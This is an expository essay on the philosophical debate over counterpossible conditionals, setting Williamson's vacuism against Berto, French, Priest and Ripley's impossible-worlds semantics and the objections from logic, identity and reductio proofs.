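# Berto, French, Priest and Ripley's reply to Williamson on counterpossibles

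## Conditionals with impossible antecedents: Williamson's view and the impossible-worlds alternative

A counterfactual conditional is a sentence of the form "if A were so, B would be so", such as "if it had not snowed, the train would have been on time". Logicians write it A □→ B and call A the antecedent and B the consequent. A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true. "If whales were fish, they would behave differently" is one if whales are mammals by nature. Some philosophers accept vacuism, the view that every counterpossible is true, whatever its consequent. Others accept nonvacuism, the view that some counterpossibles are true and some false.

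Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, defended vacuism in his 2007 book *The Philosophy of Philosophy*, and again in a 2015 lecture in Amsterdam and several later papers, where he calls the view orthodoxy. Four logicians, Francesco Berto, Rohan French, Graham Priest and David Ripley, wrote a nonvacuist reply. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (2017) responds to the book and to a chapter that was then still forthcoming. The *Journal of Philosophical Logic* received the reply in October 2016, put it online in August 2017 and printed it in 2018. Williamson read it in typescript and expanded his own 2017 paper in response, so that paper already contains some of his rejoinders.

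The impossibility at issue is metaphysical, meaning that the antecedent could not have been true in any circumstances. An antecedent can be incompatible with what we know without being impossible in this sense. Williamson gives the example "if thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished" in his 2017 paper *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. We know that thinking occurs, but the universe could have stayed lifeless, so the sentence is an ordinary counterfactual, and vacuists can agree that it is false.

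### The closest-worlds account

The standard theory of counterfactuals, developed by Robert Stalnaker, David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer, uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If it hadn't snowed, the train would have been on time" is true if the train is on time in all the possible worlds where no snow fell and which otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one. In general, A □→ B is true when B is true at all the closest possible worlds where A is true. Closeness is similarity in the respects that matter, which context largely determines.

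The theory is appealing partly because it explains why certain inferences fail. Suppose the train would have been on time without the snow. It does not follow that it would have been on time without the snow but with a drivers' strike, because the longer antecedent has different closest worlds.

Now let A be impossible. No possible world makes A true, so the class of closest A-worlds is empty, and a universal claim about an empty class is true. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles*, a survey of the debate, compares the claim that every zebra in his office is wearing pants, which is true if the office contains no zebras. So B is true at all the closest A-worlds, whatever B is. Lewis accepted the result with a shrug: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" Stalnaker reached the same result by adding a single absurd world at which every sentence is true. He used this world when no possible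 world fits the antecedent, so the consequent of a counterpossible is always true there.

The standard counterexample concerns Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who tried to square the circle: to construct, with ruler and compass, a square equal in area to a given circle. The construction is impossible. Compare:

(1) If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the South American mountains would have cared.

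(2) If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the South American mountains would not have cared.

Most people judge (1) false and (2) true, because the children knew nothing of Hobbes's geometry and had more urgent problems. On the closest-worlds account, however, both are true. Lewis doubted that we really have intuitions that such conditionals are false. Williamson accepts that we have these intuitions but denies that they are reliable.

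The pair is adapted from Nolan's *Impossible Worlds* (1997), where the false conditional was instead that if Hobbes had squared the circle, everything would have been the case. Nolan's main reason for wanting nonvacuism was the way people reason in serious disputes. Set theorists disagree about the axiom of foundation, which rules out, among other things, sets that are members of themselves. If mathematical truths are necessary, one side holds an impossible view. Yet both sides can work out what would be true if the other were right. If the axiom were false, there would be a set of the kind it forbids, but 1 would still not equal 2. Nolan finds the same pattern in disputes over logic and metaphysics, where people work out the consequences of a rival's theory without supposing that everything follows from it.

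Williamson himself describes an argument that vacuism would undermine for some philosophers. Nominalists deny that numbers and other abstract objects exist but want to keep using mathematics in science. One strategy is to treat mathematics as a fiction and reason about what would be the case if it were true and the concrete world were just as it actually is. If a claim about concrete things would be true in that case, the nominalist concludes that it is true. Many nominalists, however, think that abstract objects could not exist. Vacuism then makes the nominalist's conditional true for every claim about concrete things, including false ones, so the conclusion no longer follows.

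### Williamson's arguments for vacuism

Williamson argues for his view from general principles that do not depend on the details of Stalnaker's or Lewis's theory. In his first argument, |A| is the set of possible worlds at which A is true.

1. The set of worlds at which A □→ B is true depends only on |A| and |B|. So there is some function f such that |A □→ B| = f(|A|, |B|).
2. The conditional concerns only what would hold if A did, so the truth value of B at worlds where A is false should make no difference. Hence |A □→ B| = f(|A|, |A| ∩ |B|), where |A| ∩ |B| is the set of worlds at which both are true.
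3. If A is impossible, |A| is the empty set ∅, and so is its overlap with anything else. Then |A □→ B| = f(∅, ∅) for every B. All counterpossibles are true at exactly the same worlds.
4. A □→ A is true at every possible world, whatever A is. Applied to an impossible A, this means that f(∅, ∅) is the set of all possible worlds.
5. So every counterpossible is true at every possible world.

Step 3 alone would allow all counterpossibles to be false. Step 4 rules this out, because "if A were the case, A would be the case" looks trivially true even when A is impossible. Kocurek knows of nobody who has defended the all-false view in print, and Berto and colleagues leave it aside.

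The second, shorter argument uses the material conditional A ⊃ B, which is false only when A is true and B is false, and the operator □ ("necessarily"). A strictly implies B when □(A ⊃ B) is true, that is, when A cannot be true without B being true.

1. Strict implication yields counterfactual implication: □(A ⊃ B) ⊃ (A □→ B). If A cannot be true without B, then had A been true, B would have been true as well.
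2. An impossibility strictly implies anything: □¬A ⊃ □(A ⊃ B). If A is never true, there is no world at which A is true and B false.
3. Therefore □¬A ⊃ (A □→ B). If A is impossible, the counterfactual is true for any B.

Williamson also gives a version of the first argument that does not mention worlds. It assumes that one may always replace the antecedent of a counterfactual with a necessarily equivalent one. Any impossible A is necessarily equivalent to the contradiction "B and not B", since neither could be true. If "B and not B" were true, B would be true, because a conjunction counterfactually implies its parts. Replacing the contradiction with A gives A □→ B.

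A nonvacuist rejects the first step of each argument. Against the first argument, the nonvacuist says that possible worlds do not carry enough information. "Hobbes squared the circle" and "2 + 2 = 5" are true at the same possible worlds, namely none, yet different things would follow from them. Nonvacuists reject the replacement of necessary equivalents for the same reason. A context in which such a replacement can change the truth value is called hyperintensional, and nonvacuists hold that counterfactuals create such contexts. In the second argument, the nonvacuist accepts step 2, which is ordinary modal logic, but denies that strict implication guarantees counterfactual implication. Hobbes's squaring the circle does strictly imply that the children cared, but only because it is impossible, and a nonvacuist does not see that as a reason to accept (1).

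Berto and colleagues do not go through these arguments. In a footnote, they set aside three quick arguments at the start of Williamson's chapter because these assume principles plainly incompatible with the intuitions behind nonvacuism. That is logically fair, since the arguments are valid and anyone who is sure that (1) is false therefore has a reason to reject a premise. But it does not fully answer the arguments, because the premises are simple and general and look right for ordinary counterfactuals, so anyone who drops them should explain why. Williamson says only that the theoretical pressure towards vacuism is strong and "not obviously irresistible", and he names impossible worlds as one way to resist it.

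### True is not the same as trivial

Critics of vacuism sometimes take it to imply that counterpossibles are uninformative. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, two nonvacuists, included this in their description of the standard account. Williamson rejects that description. He claims that counterpossibles are true, and a true sentence can be informative and hard to establish.

Williamson's main example, which he had already used in *Counterpossibles*, a shorter paper for the Amsterdam Colloquium, is the conditional "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5". Since the theorem is a necessary truth, vacuism makes the conditional true. A critic may object that Andrew Wiles could then have avoided his long proof by asserting the conditional, observing that 2 + 2 is not 5, and concluding that the theorem holds. Williamson answers that a statement can't be used in a proof just because it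 is true. It has to be an axiom, or already proved, or follow from earlier steps in a way that experts can see. The Fermat conditional met none of these conditions before Wiles finished his proof.

A counterpossible can also teach its hearer something. Suppose someone suspects that Plato and Socrates were the same man. A trusted friend says that if they had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. The hearer knows that 2 + 2 could not be 5, and infers that they could not have been the same man.

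Asserting a counterpossible can still be odd even when the speaker knows it is true. For example, someone discussing seventeenth-century politics might say "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have become Lord Chancellor" on the sole ground that circles cannot be squared. According to Williamson, this is odd because a cooperative speaker would either have said outright that Hobbes could not have squared the circle or kept quiet. Otherwise, the audience will assume that the speaker knows of some link between geometry and high office.

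Williamson finds the same kind of explanation inadequate for (1). On that explanation, (1) seems false because it misleadingly suggests that the children followed Hobbes's work, but adding "I don't mean that they had heard of him" does little to make (1) sound acceptable. Kocurek also doubts the explanation, because such suggestions usually vanish when the sentence is negated, yet it sounds fine to deny that Hobbes would have ended world hunger if he had squared the circle. Williamson instead attributes the judgement that (1) is false to a fallible rule of thumb.

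### The semantics of Berto, French, Priest and Ripley

Nonvacuists commonly keep the general form of the closest-worlds account but drop its restriction to possible worlds. If (1) is false, its consequent must fail at some relevant world where Hobbes squares the circle, and any such world is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* defines an impossible world either as a way things could not have been or as a world where the laws of logic fail.

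Whether it is extravagant to posit impossible worlds depends on what one takes worlds to be. Lewis thought that other possible worlds are concrete universes like ours. For him an impossible world would be a real place where contradictions are literally true, and he rejected such worlds. Most philosophers treat worlds as abstract representations, for instance as sets of sentences. Nolan points out that anyone who believes in consistent sets of sentences already believes in inconsistent ones, so accepting impossible worlds requires little further commitment. Berto and colleagues take no position on what worlds are.

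Their formal language has the usual connectives, □ for "necessarily", ◇ for "possibly" and the counterfactual □→. An interpretation of it consists of:

- a set W of worlds;
- a subset P of W, the possible worlds, the remaining worlds being impossible;
- for each formula A, an accessibility relation R_A between worlds, where w R_A w′ means that w′ is the same as w, other things equal, except that A holds there;
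- a valuation ν, which gives the value 1 (true) or 0 (false) to each atomic sentence at every world, and to *every* formula, however complex, at each impossible world.

At possible worlds, the usual rules determine whether complex sentences are true. "Not A" is true when A is not, and "A and B" is true when both parts are. □A is true when A is true at every world in P, and ◇A is true when A is true at some world in P. At impossible worlds, the valuation assigns each formula a truth value separately, without following any rules, so "A and B" may be true where A is false. For any collection of sentences and any sentence outside it, there may be an impossible world where everything in the collection is true and the other sentence is not.

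The clause for the counterfactual at a possible world w is:

A □→ B is true at w if and only if B is true at every w′ such that w R_A w′.

(Berto and colleagues print w as the world where B must be true. This is evidently a slip for w′, since otherwise the clause would test the consequent at the starting world.) An argument is valid when it preserves truth at every possible world of every interpretation, so impossible worlds can never make a classically valid argument in "and", "or" and "not" invalid. They don't affect □ and ◇ either, only counterfactuals.

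Berto and colleagues add two conditions that tie R_A to its intended meaning. First, if w R_A w′, then A is true at w′. This makes A □→ A valid, since every world one consults is an A-world. Second, if A is true at w, then w R_A w, so w is among the worlds to consult. This secures modus ponens, the inference from A and A □→ B to B, because if both premises are true at w, then w is one of the worlds at which B must be true.

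A model with two worlds is enough to make a counterpossible false. Let @ be possible and w impossible, and let A be a logical falsehood, such as "p and not p". Let w be the only world accessible from @ under R_A, and let the valuation make A true and B false at w. Since B fails at an accessible world, A □→ B is false at @. Both conditions on R_A can hold in this model.

The same two worlds show where Williamson's arguments fail for a nonvacuist. If B is also false at @, then A and B are true at exactly the same possible worlds, namely none. But A □→ A is true at @ and A □→ B is false there, so the truth value of a counterfactual does not depend only on the possible worlds at which its parts are true. The strict implication □(A ⊃ B) is also true at @, because A is false at the only possible world, even though the counterfactual A □→ B is false there.

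To represent the Hobbes pair, let A be "Hobbes secretly squared the circle", false at @ and true at w, and let B be "the children cared". If B is false and "not B" is true at w, then (1) is false and (2) is true. These truth values depend on the choice of w. If @ instead accessed a world where the children did care, they would be reversed, and the formalism allows this. The model shows that one can coherently hold some counterpossibles false, but it leaves open which impossible worlds are relevant to a given English sentence.

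Nolan answers that question by appealing to similarity. A world like ours except that Hobbes secretly succeeded is strange, but far less strange than one where every sentence is true. Attempts to measure similarity exactly have had mixed success. Brogaard and Salerno proposed, in part, to count the sentences at a world that conflict with the background facts, and Williamson objected that counting is of little use when the worlds contain infinitely many sentences. Berto and colleagues allow talk of similarity but avoid committing to it, preferring to explain R_A in terms of other things being equal.

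### The Strangeness of Impossibility Condition

A third condition, the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition (SIC), keeps impossible worlds out of the evaluation of ordinary counterfactuals. Nobody judging what would happen if kangaroos had no tails, for example, considers worlds where kangaroos both have tails and lack them. SIC requires R_A to lead only to possible worlds whenever A is true at some possible world. In terms of closeness, every possible world is closer to a given possible world than any impossible world is. The two-world model satisfies SIC because its antecedent is true at no possible world.

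Berto and colleagues find SIC natural on their reading of R_A. If A is possible, then a world just like a possible world except that A is true ought to be possible too. They also say that SIC validates Williamson's principle that if A is possible and A □→ B, then B is possible. French (2024), in *Reflection*, corrects this. The principle that matches SIC is that if A is possible and B is necessary, then A □→ B. To see the difference, suppose that A is possible but w has access to no world under R_A. Then SIC holds trivially, and A □→ B is true at w for every B, including impossible ones. Williamson's principle follows only if one adds that w has access to at least one world under R_A whenever A is possible.

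Nonvacuists are divided over SIC. Berto and colleagues list Nolan among those who reject it, but he is more hesitant in his 1997 paper, where he says he was "tempted to impose" the condition but came to suspect that it sometimes fails. His example concerns intuitionistic logic, a rival to classical logic in which "A or not A" is not a law. An open-minded classical logician might accept that if experts came to prefer intuitionistic logic as a basis for mathematics, and it led to breakthroughs in many fields, it would turn out to be the correct logic. But all of that could happen without intuitionistic logic being correct, and if classical logic is in fact correct, SIC makes the conditional false. Nolan allows that the sentence may be about evidence and not a genuine counterfactual.

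Kocurek retells an example from David Vander Laan that is harder to dismiss. A student writes a program that searches for a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. Consider "if this program were to print 'Contradiction!', Peano arithmetic would be consistent". This sounds false. But a malfunctioning computer could print the word, so the antecedent is possible, and the consistency of arithmetic is presumably necessary. SIC therefore makes the sentence true. We seem to judge it false because we hold fixed that the program works as written, and a world where it does so and still prints "Contradiction!" is impossible. So "other things equal" is not an obvious ground for SIC, since the working of the program is one of the other things. French believes that the known counterexamples can be answered, and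 cites earlier work by Berto and Mark Jago for the answer.

Nonvacuism can do without SIC, but the condition greatly limits the inferences it has to give up. The semantics does not validate the rule that whatever follows logically from the counterfactual consequences of A is itself a counterfactual consequence of A, nor the inference from strict to counterfactual implication. With SIC, both remain correct whenever the antecedent is possible, which covers nearly all everyday use. French makes this precise by translating the vacuist's A □→ B as the nonvacuist's "either A is impossible, or A □→ B". French proves that a sentence is a theorem of a vacuist logic close to Williamson's exactly when its translation is a theorem of the corresponding nonvacuist logic with SIC.

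## Objections from logic, identity and mathematical proof

### Weak logic

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy*, Williamson complained that nonvacuists seem to reject elementary principles of the logic of counterfactuals, but he did not name the principles. Berto and colleagues therefore take two from a logic that he uses elsewhere:

- REFLEXIVITY: A □→ A. Every supposition counterfactually implies itself.
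- CLOSURE: if B₁, …, Bₙ logically imply C, then A □→ B₁, …, A □→ Bₙ together imply A □→ C.

People rely on CLOSURE whenever they work out what follows from a supposition. For example, someone who thinks Ann and Bob would both have come to the party if it had been on a Saturday will conclude that Ann would have come.

The impossible-worlds semantics validates REFLEXIVITY but not CLOSURE. If it validated both, then given classical logic any contradiction would counterfactually imply any other:

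1. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so "p and not p" implies "q and not q".
2. By CLOSURE, if A □→ (p ∧ ¬p), then A □→ (q ∧ ¬q).
3. Let A be "p and not p" itself. Then if (p ∧ ¬p) □→ (p ∧ ¬p), it follows that (p ∧ ¬p) □→ (q ∧ ¬q).
4. REFLEXIVITY gives (p ∧ ¬p) □→ (p ∧ ¬p). Therefore (p ∧ ¬p) □→ (q ∧ ¬q).

REFLEXIVITY, CLOSURE and classical logic together imply that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining. Nonvacuists who think this conditional is false have to give up one of the three, and Berto and colleagues give up CLOSURE. An example from Kocurek makes this choice look natural. Conjunction elimination is the rule that takes us from "A and B" to "A". Suppose that if every instance of this rule had failed, Priya and Quinn would both be sad. To conclude from this that Priya would be sad, we would have to use the rule whose failure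 we are supposing.

Lewis, however, used almost the same derivation to argue for vacuism. In Williamson's reconstruction, replacing "q and not q" with any sentence shows that a contradiction counterfactually implies everything. The derivation is valid, so the two sides disagree only about whether CLOSURE is more credible than the judgement that the conditional about rain is false.

Berto and colleagues replace CLOSURE with P-CLOSURE, which adds the premise that A is possible. P-CLOSURE holds in their semantics given SIC. Suppose that A is possible and that A □→ B₁, …, A □→ Bₙ are all true at a possible world w. By SIC, R_A relates w only to possible worlds. B₁, …, Bₙ are true at all of those worlds. Possible worlds obey classical logic, so C, which follows from B₁, …, Bₙ, is also true at all of them, and A □→ C is therefore true at w. The derivation about contradictions now fails because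 "p and not p" is impossible.

Berto, French, Priest and Ripley conclude that "adding impossible worlds loses us nothing", which is a little too strong. We can't apply P-CLOSURE without first establishing that the antecedent is possible, and sometimes we don't know whether it is. Before Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could work out what would follow if it were false. CLOSURE licenses that reasoning, but P-CLOSURE doesn't, because they didn't know whether the theorem could be false.

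Williamson directs his rejoinder at Brogaard and Salerno, who also keep the usual rules only for possible antecedents, but it applies here too. A nonvacuist replaces Stalnaker's and Lewis's strong, simple logics with one "patched up with messy adjustments and repairs" to handle a rare case. Williamson asks how speakers could have come to use a conditional with such an odd logic.

In the semantics of Berto and colleagues, a single condition, SIC, restores all the usual inferences for possible antecedents. This makes the complaint weaker than it would be if each rule needed its own exception. But it also makes the reply depend heavily on SIC, which some nonvacuists reject.

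Williamson also has to restrict CLOSURE. Let "actually A" be true at any world exactly when A is true at the actual world. "It is raining but not actually raining" is then always false at the actual world, so on one standard definition its negation is a logical truth. CLOSURE would imply that if it had been raining but not actually raining, a contradiction would have been true. On a dry day that is wrong, because the antecedent describes a possible world where it rains. Williamson therefore restricts CLOSURE for languages that contain such an operator. He can add that the rule that logical truths are necessary needs the same restriction, so the exception is not specific to counterfactuals.

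The derivation from CLOSURE concerns only logically inconsistent antecedents. "Gold has atomic number 50" is metaphysically impossible if gold has 79 protons by nature, but it contradicts no law of logic. A moderate nonvacuist could therefore keep CLOSURE and still hold that some conditionals about gold are false. *Classical Counterpossibles* (French, Girard and Ripley 2020) presents four theories that combine nonvacuism with classical logic. Two forbid vacuously true counterfactuals, and two allow them when the antecedent is inconceivable as well as impossible. As Kocurek notes, the paper's models leave out logically impossible worlds, so no world in them makes "p and not p" true. If a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds at all the relevant worlds, "if p and not p, then p and not p" can be true only vacuously. So a theory that keeps CLOSURE by excluding logically impossible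 worlds and also forbids vacuous truth has to give up REFLEXIVITY for contradictions.

Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, separate two kinds of impossible world. Some break metaphysical laws but obey classical logic, while others break logic as well. When a conditional's antecedent is logically possible, only worlds that obey classical logic are used to evaluate it. For example, suppose that gold would have been a soft metal if its atomic number had been 50. Huang and Wen's rule lets us infer that it would have been a metal, but P-CLOSURE does not, because the antecedent is metaphysically impossible. Their system thus confines failures of CLOSURE to logically impossible antecedents, but it needs two kinds of necessity to do so, which Williamson could count as a further repair.

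### Substituting one name for another

"Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for the planet Venus. Both sides accept that if a and b are the same thing, they could not have been different things, so it is impossible that Hesperus should not be Phosphorus. Compare:

(3) If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus.

(4) If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus.

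Sentence (4) differs from (3) only in having "Phosphorus" in place of "Hesperus" in the consequent. Berto and colleagues hold that (3) is true, as an instance of REFLEXIVITY, and that (4) is false. If Hesperus and Phosphorus had been distinct, there would still be no reason to expect either to be distinct from itself.

Their semantics allows substitution to fail, but only inside a counterfactual, because it constrains identity only at possible worlds. At those worlds, a = a is always true, names of the same thing are interchangeable in simple sentences, and identity statements never vary in truth value between them. Impossible worlds have no such constraints, so "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" can be true and "Phosphorus is not Phosphorus" false at one of them. If (3) and (4) are evaluated only at that world, (3) is true and (4) is false.

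Williamson thinks substitution is plainly valid there. In his example, a rocket would have hit Hesperus if it had continued on its course. Hesperus is Phosphorus, so the rocket would have hit Phosphorus if it had continued on its course. Berto and colleagues agree that the conclusion is true if the premises are, but deny that the argument's form guarantees this. They add an unstated premise, that the rocket could have continued on its course. Given SIC, only possible worlds then matter, and Hesperus is Phosphorus at all of them.

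In his 2007 book Williamson also gave a general reason to expect substitution to work in counterfactuals. Substitution fails in sentences about how people represent things, such as "Alice believes that Hesperus is bright", because Alice may not know that Hesperus is Phosphorus. But counterfactuals, he argued, are about the planet and not about how anyone thinks of it. Berto and colleagues reply that a context can be hyperintensional without being about representations. Their example is grounding, the relation between a fact and the facts in virtue of which it obtains, which many philosophers treat as both hyperintensional and independent of anyone's thoughts. Likewise, an impossible world where Hesperus is not Phosphorus is no more about what people know than a world where something travels faster than light. Kocurek points out that the truth of a sentence can depend on which name it contains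 even though the sentence is about a planet and not about names.

The reply conflates hyperintensionality with opacity, which Williamson distinguishes. A context is opaque if swapping two names of the same thing can change the truth value, and transparent if it cannot. A context can be hyperintensional and still transparent. Suppose that propositions consist of objects and properties, whatever their names, and that a sentence formed with a certain connective is true exactly when the two sentences it joins express the same proposition. The connective distinguishes between necessary truths about different things, but not between "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright". Examples that show only that grounding is hyperintensional therefore do not show that counterfactuals are opaque. Berto and colleagues acknowledge that nonvacuism does not itself require substitution to fail, but they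 think similar intuitions support both claims.

However, a nonvacuist who kept counterfactuals transparent would lose much of the point of nonvacuism. Williamson supposes that a mental event m is in fact identical with a physical event p, and that a rival theory T* holds them to be distinct. If T* were true, m would not be p. But m would also be m, so by substitution m would be p. T* therefore has contradictory counterfactual consequences even if it is internally coherent. Williamson takes this to limit what one can do with counterpossibles in metaphysics. It gives a nonvacuist who wants to reason fairly about a rival's theory a strong motive for rejecting transparency.

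Williamson replies with a dilemma. If substitution fails only in counterpossibles, counterfactuals are transparent when the antecedent is possible and opaque when it is not. He calls this "an implausibly hybrid semantics" and compares it to a theory of conditional probability that uses objective chances unless the condition has zero chance, in which case it uses someone's degrees of belief. If substitution also fails in ordinary counterfactuals, there should be convincing examples, and Brogaard and Salerno give none. Williamson is mainly discussing Brogaard and Salerno here, but he also refers to the definition of validity in the typescript by Berto and colleagues.

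Brogaard and Salerno are more exposed to this charge, because they measure the closeness of impossible worlds partly by what a speaker can infer a priori but keep Lewis's objective measure for possible worlds. Berto and colleagues use a single truth clause for A □→ B, whether or not A is possible, and explain R_A in both cases as holding other things equal. The conditional therefore has only one meaning, and its transparency for possible antecedents follows from which worlds the clause quantifies over.

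This answers the charge about the conditional, but the account still treats possible and impossible worlds differently. Impossible worlds, unlike possible ones, need not obey the laws of logic and identity, and SIC excludes them whenever the antecedent is possible. Williamson also asks why speakers handle counterpossibles so much like other counterfactuals if the two work differently. "Other things equal" is a uniform answer, but it explains little without an account of which things stay equal at impossible worlds.

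There are other ways to avoid a hybrid. Kocurek treats all counterfactuals as opaque and supplies a different missing premise for the rocket argument, namely that if the rocket had continued on its course, Hesperus would still have been Phosphorus. The same rule then covers possible and impossible antecedents. Kocurek also describes Barbara Vetter's view that failures of substitution indicate an epistemic reading, on which a conditional concerns what our evidence supports. She holds that counterpossibles can be false on that reading but are always true on the one Williamson has in mind.

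A uniform truth clause does nothing to meet Williamson's objection about synonyms. "Furze" and "gorse" are two words for the same shrub. Consider:

(5) If this were furze but not gorse, it would be furze but not gorse.

(6) If this were furze but not gorse, it would be furze but not furze.

Suppose that "furze" and "gorse" mean the same, and that the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its words and how they fit together. Then (5) and (6) mean the same, so they have the same truth value. But a semantics with impossible worlds will typically make (5) true and (6) false, since supposing that furze and gorse are different plants seems less extreme than supposing a contradiction. So the words do not mean the same. The argument works for any pair of supposed synonyms, and Williamson concludes that the semantics in effect treats a counterfactual as if it quoted its parts.

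The objection applies directly to Berto and colleagues, whose impossible worlds assign truth values to sentences one by one. A nonvacuist could require synonyms to be interchangeable at every world. The antecedent of (5) and (6) would then be equivalent to "this is furze but not furze", and (6) would be true. This seems tolerable for real synonyms, but it overrides one intuition about an impossible supposition while relying on others, and it restricts impossible worlds, which Berto and colleagues leave completely unrestricted.

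### Proof by reductio

In a proof by reductio ad absurdum, one supposes something, derives an absurdity from it, and concludes that the supposition is false. Williamson's example is a variation on Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number. Write p! for the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p. Then:

(7) If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime.

(8) If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be composite.

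(9) If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be both prime and composite.

The argument for (7) is that every number from 2 to p divides p! and so leaves a remainder of 1 when it divides p! + 1. If p were the largest prime, all the primes would be among those numbers, so p! + 1 would have no prime factor except itself. (In fact p! + 1 is not always prime. For example, 5! + 1 = 121 = 11 × 11.) The argument for (8) is that p! + 1 is larger than p, so it would not be prime if p were the largest prime. Together, (7) and (8) give (9). Since no number is both prime and composite, there is no largest prime.

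Nonvacuists can accept the last step. If p were the largest prime, modus ponens would yield a contradiction, so p is not the largest prime. It is harder for them to explain why (7), (8) and (9) are true, because they make counterpossibles false by evaluating them at worlds where deductions like these fail. Williamson argues that the same problem arises whenever mathematicians can derive an obvious impossibility from a hidden one. The conditional linking the two is part of the proof, but the nonvacuist's worlds can falsify it. The step from (7) and (8) to (9) is a further problem, because it uses CLOSURE with an impossible antecedent, which P-CLOSURE does not cover.

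Berto and colleagues mention the quick answer that "if A were so, B would be so" is here just a way of saying "B follows from the assumption that A". Williamson objects that mathematicians and logicians would then have mistaken loose speech for strict speech. If nonvacuists can say that careful reasoners make that mistake, vacuists can say that people who judge some counterpossibles false are making a different one.

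Their main answer is that context determines which facts we hold fixed. The standard example is Julius Caesar in the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb if we hold fixed the weapons of the 1950s, but catapults if we hold fixed the weapons he knew. The semantics represents a change of context as a change in R_A. People following the proof about primes hold ordinary arithmetic fixed, so they consider only worlds where it still holds, and (7), (8) and (9) are all true. In a discussion of finitism, the view that the numbers come to an end, one might instead say that if there were a greatest number, there would be a greatest prime, since one no longer holds fixed that every number has a successor.

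They use the same idea to answer an argument from Williamson's 2007 book. I am asked what 5 + 7 is, and I answer 11. Consider:

(10) If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum right.

(11) If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum wrong.

Williamson argues that (10) is as well supported as (11), although at first (10) seems false and (11) true. He reasons that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after subtracting 1 eleven more times, 0 would be 1. The speaker gave 0 right answers, so the speaker would have given 1, and would therefore have got the sum right.

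Berto and colleagues reply that the argument for (10) requires us to hold more fixed than the argument for (11). For (11), we need to hold fixed only the question, my answer of 11, and the fact that 11 is not 13. Williamson's argument for (10) also needs the rules of subtraction and the connection between the number of right answers and getting an answer right. Without some special context, a person who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 has no reason to hold the rules of subtraction fixed.

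They then say that the contexts where (10) is true are a "superset" of those where (11) is true, which is a slip for "subset". Any context that holds fixed every fact on the list for (10) also holds fixed every fact on the shorter list for (11), but not the other way round. So (11) is true wherever Williamson's argument for (10) succeeds, and in other contexts too. Nolan, in *Counterpossibles, Consequence and Context*, also takes them to mean that (11) is true in a much wider range of contexts. The comparison covers only contexts where Williamson's argument supports (10). A context that held fixed my getting the sum right would make (10) true for another reason.

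Nolan himself concedes more to Williamson. He describes a "logic classroom context", in which the closest worlds are those that obey the correct logic, and perhaps the correct mathematics, so speakers can turn almost any valid argument into a true conditional. An old joke shows how such a context arises. If 2 + 2 were 5, then, subtracting 3 from both sides, 1 would be 2. Bertrand Russell and the pope are two people, so they would be one, and Russell would be the pope. Nolan thinks the conclusion may well be true in the context the reasoning has created by the end of the joke. Williamson's subtractions create a similar context for (10), but that does not make (10) true in the conversation where it first seemed false.

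Williamson answers that one can reject almost any deductive argument by claiming that the context changed, so the claim needs specific support. He accepts the Caesar example but finds (9) very different. The consequent of (9) makes it obvious that we cannot maintain the supposition while holding ordinary mathematics fixed. If context determined whether we hold mathematics fixed, considering (9) should move us into a context where we let it vary, and (9) should then sound false. Yet the argument for (9) remains compelling. He adds that context may change how given worlds are ranked, but it does not follow that context can change which worlds are ranked.

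The remark about ranking has little force against Berto and colleagues. Their set of worlds includes the impossible ones from the start, and a change of context affects only which of them R_A reaches. Saying that impossible worlds were never among those ranked assumes the standard theory. The observation about (9) is harder to answer because the finitist example concerns a different sentence, but a nonvacuist can extend the example. In a discussion of what would be so if the numbers ended at some prime p, there would be no number p! + 1, and (9) sounds false. Hearing (9) that way takes some preparation, whereas our judgments of the Caesar sentences change almost without effort, and this difference is evidence for Williamson.

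Kocurek finds both accounts of these proofs reasonable but incomplete. Nonvacuists need independent evidence that the context shifts. Vacuists need to explain why mathematicians may assert (9) at one stage of a proof and not at another, even though, on their view, (9) and every other conditional with the same antecedent were true all along.

Nonvacuists could avoid the problem by conceding that all counterfactuals with logically or mathematically impossible antecedents are true, while insisting that some counterfactuals with impossible antecedents about the natures of things are false. Williamson's subtractions offer no obvious way to derive an arbitrary conclusion from "water is hydrogen peroxide". But he considers this position unstable, because the same kind of intuition supports both sorts of example, and if it is mistaken about mathematics, it may be mistaken about water. Nonvacuists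 would also have to give up their best-known example, because squaring the circle is mathematically impossible.

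## Williamson's heuristic explanation and his account of modal knowledge

Williamson agrees that (1), on which the sick children would have cared if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, seems false. Since he thinks it is true, he has to explain the mistake. He attributes it to a heuristic, a mental shortcut that gives the right answer in most cases but not in all. He calls it HCC*:

If you accept one of A □→ B and A □→ ¬B, reject the other.

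Williamson describes how this works in his own case. He imagines Hobbes doing geometry alone in his room and asks himself whether the children would have cared. He decides that they would not have, so he accepts (2) and is then inclined to reject (1) because it is the opposite of (2). His reasoning so far has not relied on the impossibility of the construction. He then remembers that opposite conditionals can both be true when their antecedent is impossible, and he overrules his inclination to reject (1).

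On a vacuist theory, HCC* is a sensible shortcut. If A □→ B and A □→ ¬B are both true, then a contradiction would be true if A were true, so A is impossible. HCC* therefore leads people to reject a truth only when the antecedent is impossible, and impossible antecedents are rare in everyday talk.

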